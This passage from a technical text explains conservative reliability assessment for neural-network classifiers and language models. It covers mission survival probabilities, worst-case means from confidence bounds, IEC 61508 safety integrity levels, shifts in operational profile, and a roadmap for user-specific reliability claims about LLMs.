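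Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a required pmi. If the robot is allowed to lose its safe distance once in 10,000 demands, the classifier needs a pmi of 0.01 under independence but 0.0005 with the 20% figure. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, describe dividing a requirement between two dependent channels as an open challenge. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable accident rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that there may be too little data on their performance.

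### Surviving a whole mission

A fault tree of this kind uses the probability of failure on one demand. An operator may instead want to know the chance that the classifier completes a mission of $N$ demands without failure. If the pmi is $\lambda$ and the demands are independent, that chance is $(1-\lambda)^N$. With the Siemens figure of 0.0049, the chance of 100 failure-free demands is 0.61. A 99% chance would require a pmi of about 0.0001, roughly fifty times lower. If failures come in runs, the chance of a failure-free mission is higher at the same pmi.

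The assessor does not know the pmi exactly, and this uncertainty changes the chance of failure-free operation. Suppose the pmi is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.0088, so its mean is 0.0049. The chance of 100 failure-free demands is 0.90 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. The average of these is 0.66, while using the mean pmi gives 0.61. For 1,000 demands, the average is 0.18, while using the mean pmi gives 0.007.

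The difference arises because $(1-\lambda)^N$ is a convex function of $\lambda$, which means that its curve bends upwards. The average of two points on such a curve is never below the curve at their midpoint. The same holds for any distribution of the pmi, a result known as Jensen's inequality:

$$E\big[(1-\lambda)^N\big] \ge (1-E[\lambda])^N .$$

A survival probability calculated from the mean is therefore never too high, as long as the mean is correct and the demands are independent. If the mean is wrong, the calculated probability can be much further off. For example, if the true pmi of the Siemens classifier is close to its test error of 0.0180, the chance of 100 failure-free demands is about 0.16.

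### The highest mean that fits a bound

The probability of failure on the next demand is the mean of the assessor's distribution for the pmi, and an upper bound does not determine this mean. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the problem arose at Sizewell B. The protection system originally needed a pfd of 0.0001, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then showed that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of 0.0001, so they could treat 0.001 as the true value.

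Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor believes with probability $1-x$ that the pfd is below $y$, and will say nothing more. The worst distribution that fits this belief puts probability $1-x$ at $y$ and the remaining $x$ at 1, where the system fails on every demand. The mean is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy .$$

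To treat 0.001 as the true pfd on the strength of a bound of 0.0001, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in that bound.

For the Siemens example, $x$ is 0.025 and $y$ is 0.0049, so the mean can be as high as 0.030, six times the bound. The calculation treats 97.5% as a degree of belief, which a frequentist confidence level does not provide by itself. The table compares the conclusions that follow from a known pmi with those that follow from the bound alone.

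| Quantity | If the pmi is exactly 0.0049 | If the assessor has only 97.5% confidence that it is below 0.0049 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on the next demand | 0.0049 | at most 0.030 |
| Expected number of failures in 100 demands | 0.49 | at most 3.0 |
| Chance of 100 failure-free demands | 0.61 | at least 0.60 |

The last row hardly changes, because the 2.5% doubt can remove at most 2.5% of the chance of survival. If the assessor instead put the worst mean of 0.030 into $(1-\lambda)^N$, the result would be 0.05. Bishop and colleagues warn against this substitution. Jensen's inequality shows that it is conservative, but here the result is too low by a factor of twelve.

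Bloomfield and colleagues call their reasoning "unforgiving". Having 97.5% confidence in a bound can never guarantee a mean below 0.025, however low the bound is. For a requirement of 0.00001, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a bound lower than that, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe such a statement. In the 2011 paper they co-wrote, all three judge the result too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone.

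One objection is that an assessor would soon notice a classifier that fails on every demand. If the assessor can show that the pmi is at most 100 times the Siemens bound, the highest mean falls from 0.030 to 0.017. If the pmi is at most ten times the bound, it falls to 0.0060. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such limits but consider them harder to defend.

New tests offer a better solution. The equations of Bishop and colleagues give the highest mean after further failure-free demands, provided that the demands represent real use and the oracle is perfect. Applied to the Siemens bound, they give these results:

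| Further failure-free demands | Highest mean pmi |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.0058 |
| 50 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0050 |

A few dozen demands remove nearly all the effect of the doubt. But the guaranteed mean never falls below 0.0049, because the assessor has not said how far below the bound the pmi might be.

A cell-based estimate can contribute to later operational testing. In the 2020 framework, evidence from design, training and robustness checks gives initial confidence in a bound, and conservative Bayesian inference updates that confidence with results from operation. Dong and colleagues intend their pmi estimate to supply the initial confidence. Images already used to label cells cannot be reused as operational tests, because that would count the same data twice.

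### Doubt about the assumptions

The 97.5% applies only if the model's assumptions are true. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an assessor should express doubt about assumptions, reasoning and evidence as a probability too. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the assumptions behind the Siemens bound hold. If they fail, nothing is guaranteed, so the confidence in the bound is at least

$$0.95 \times 0.975 = 0.926 .$$

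The doubt about the bound almost triples, from 2.5% to 7.4%, and the highest possible mean rises from 0.030 to 0.078. More tests inside the cells cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above 95%, because they give no information about whether the assumptions hold.

The grid version of the Liverpool model states six assumptions. If each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%, which would reduce the guaranteed confidence to 0.917.

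This calculation can be too pessimistic, because a bound may still hold when one of its assumptions is false. If the only doubt is whether errors in different cells are correlated, the assessor can use the wider bound of 0.0069 from the previous sections, which allows for perfect correlation. A general 5% doubt is better suited to problems whose effects the assessor cannot calculate, such as wrong labels in empty cells.

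The approach's weakness is that the 5% is a judgement. Bishop and colleagues concede that the effect of such doubt is hard to quantify and that quantifying it will probably depend on experts. Some engineers deny that software reliability can be quantified at all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) have since combined several existing ideas into Assurance 2.0, an approach to justified confidence.

### Safety integrity levels

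IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that respond to rare demands, each level covers a tenfold range of average pfd. The last column below assumes independent demands and a pfd at the upper limit of the range.

| Level | Average pfd | Chance of 100 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.37 |
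| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.90 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.99 |

Safety integrity levels (SILs) refer to an average probability of failure. The Siemens bound of 0.0049 is in the SIL 2 range, but the highest mean that fits the bound is 0.030, which is in the SIL 1 range. Guaranteeing a mean below 0.01, as SIL 2 requires, would take about 99.5% confidence in the bound instead of 97.5%.

There is reason for caution even without assuming the worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an assessor whose most likely value for a pfd is 0.003, well inside SIL 2. They describe the assessor's beliefs with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values. If the assessor is only 67% sure that the pfd is below 0.01, the mean pfd is 0.01, on the border with SIL 1.

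Bloomfield and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 12 experts to judge a nuclear safety function. Three expected a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the function met SIL 2 or better, but their beliefs implied a mean failure rate of about 0.01. The researchers therefore recommend claiming one SIL below the most likely level, and at least two below if the case rests mainly on compliance with a development process.

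IEC 61508 gives little guidance on how confident an assessor has to be. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it requires 70% confidence for some hardware data, while its part on software does not mention confidence.

The pfd ranges also don't apply to most cameras, because they cover only functions that act no more than once a year. For more frequent demands, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, to 0.00001 for SIL 1. A classifier that processes ten images per second with a pmi of 0.0049 makes about 176 errors per hour. To meet the limit, the rest of the vehicle would have to keep all but about one in 18 million of those errors from becoming dangerous failures.

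### When the operational profile changes

When the operational profile changes, the assessor has to recalculate the pmi, the upper bound and the survival probability. The table shows this recalculation for the three-cell classifier and its new customer, who sends 15% of demands to cell 3 instead of 5%. It uses the same 1,000 tests per cell and treats the weights as known.

| | Original profile | New profile |
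|---|---|---|
| Estimated pmi | 0.0067 | 0.0166 |
| 97.5% upper bound | 0.0086 | 0.0198 |
| Chance of 100 failure-free demands | 0.51 | 0.19 |

If a mission has 50 demands under each profile, the assessor multiplies the two survival probabilities, which gives 0.31. The assessor also has to update the fault tree. If cell 3 represents fog, for instance, a backup that depends on clear air will fail more often too.

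If fog becomes both thicker and more frequent, the bound needs new tests of cell 3 as well as new weights. The cells may also need to change. Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring the smallest distance between data points with different labels and dividing the space again if that distance changes significantly. They also suggest estimating the profile continuously during operation and using change-point detectors, algorithms for finding sudden shifts in a stream of data.

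### Reliability for particular users

Customers of one language model can have very different profiles. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that an assessor should therefore state a reliability claim for a specified group of users, and proposes a research roadmap with six parts:

- define the users, the task and what counts as a failure;
- estimate how often these users make each kind of request, and update the estimate;
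- measure the errors of the people or models that judge the answers;
- measure how failures vary when users phrase the same request differently;
- model dependence within and between conversations;
- combine the results into a bound, with rules for when to reassess it.

The second and fourth parts resemble the cell method, with kinds of request instead of cells and different phrasings instead of the inputs within a cell. Zhao warns the assessor not to count the different phrasings again if the operational profile already includes them.

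His example is a customer-support system that handles billing disputes. The company will accept it only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. In an invented assessment, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the bound is 2.9%, so the company does not accept the system, even though its true failure rate may be below 2.5%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. At the same observed failure rate, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%, and more if the conversations were positively correlated.

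Failure probabilities can also differ widely between customers when the average is 1.8%. If every customer has the same failure probability, each has an 83% chance of having ten conversations without a serious failure. If one customer in ten has a failure probability of 18% per conversation and the rest have zero, the average is still 1.8%. A randomly chosen customer then has a 91% chance of having ten conversations without a serious failure, but a customer in the affected group has only a 14% chance.

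Zhao leaves most questions about dependence to future research. Turns within one conversation are linked, and separate conversations may also share a customer, a service fault or the same retrieved documents. Researchers still have to find out which of these links materially change the estimate and how much information a set of linked tests contains. Zhao suggests clustered analysis or models with hidden states, but considers neither suitable for every case. How users phrase a request may also depend on the conversation so far, so researchers cannot simply treat results from the fourth and fifth parts of the roadmap as independent.

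It is also unknown how to combine uncertainty about dependence with uncertainty about the profile and the judges, especially when an assessor chooses tests adaptively or reassesses the system repeatedly. Zhao proposes using controlled studies with known risks to check whether the resulting bounds hold as often as claimed. Nobody has yet validated the roadmap as a whole. When the data fit several models of dependence, Zhao recommends reporting a conservative bound or stating that the evidence does not support the claim.
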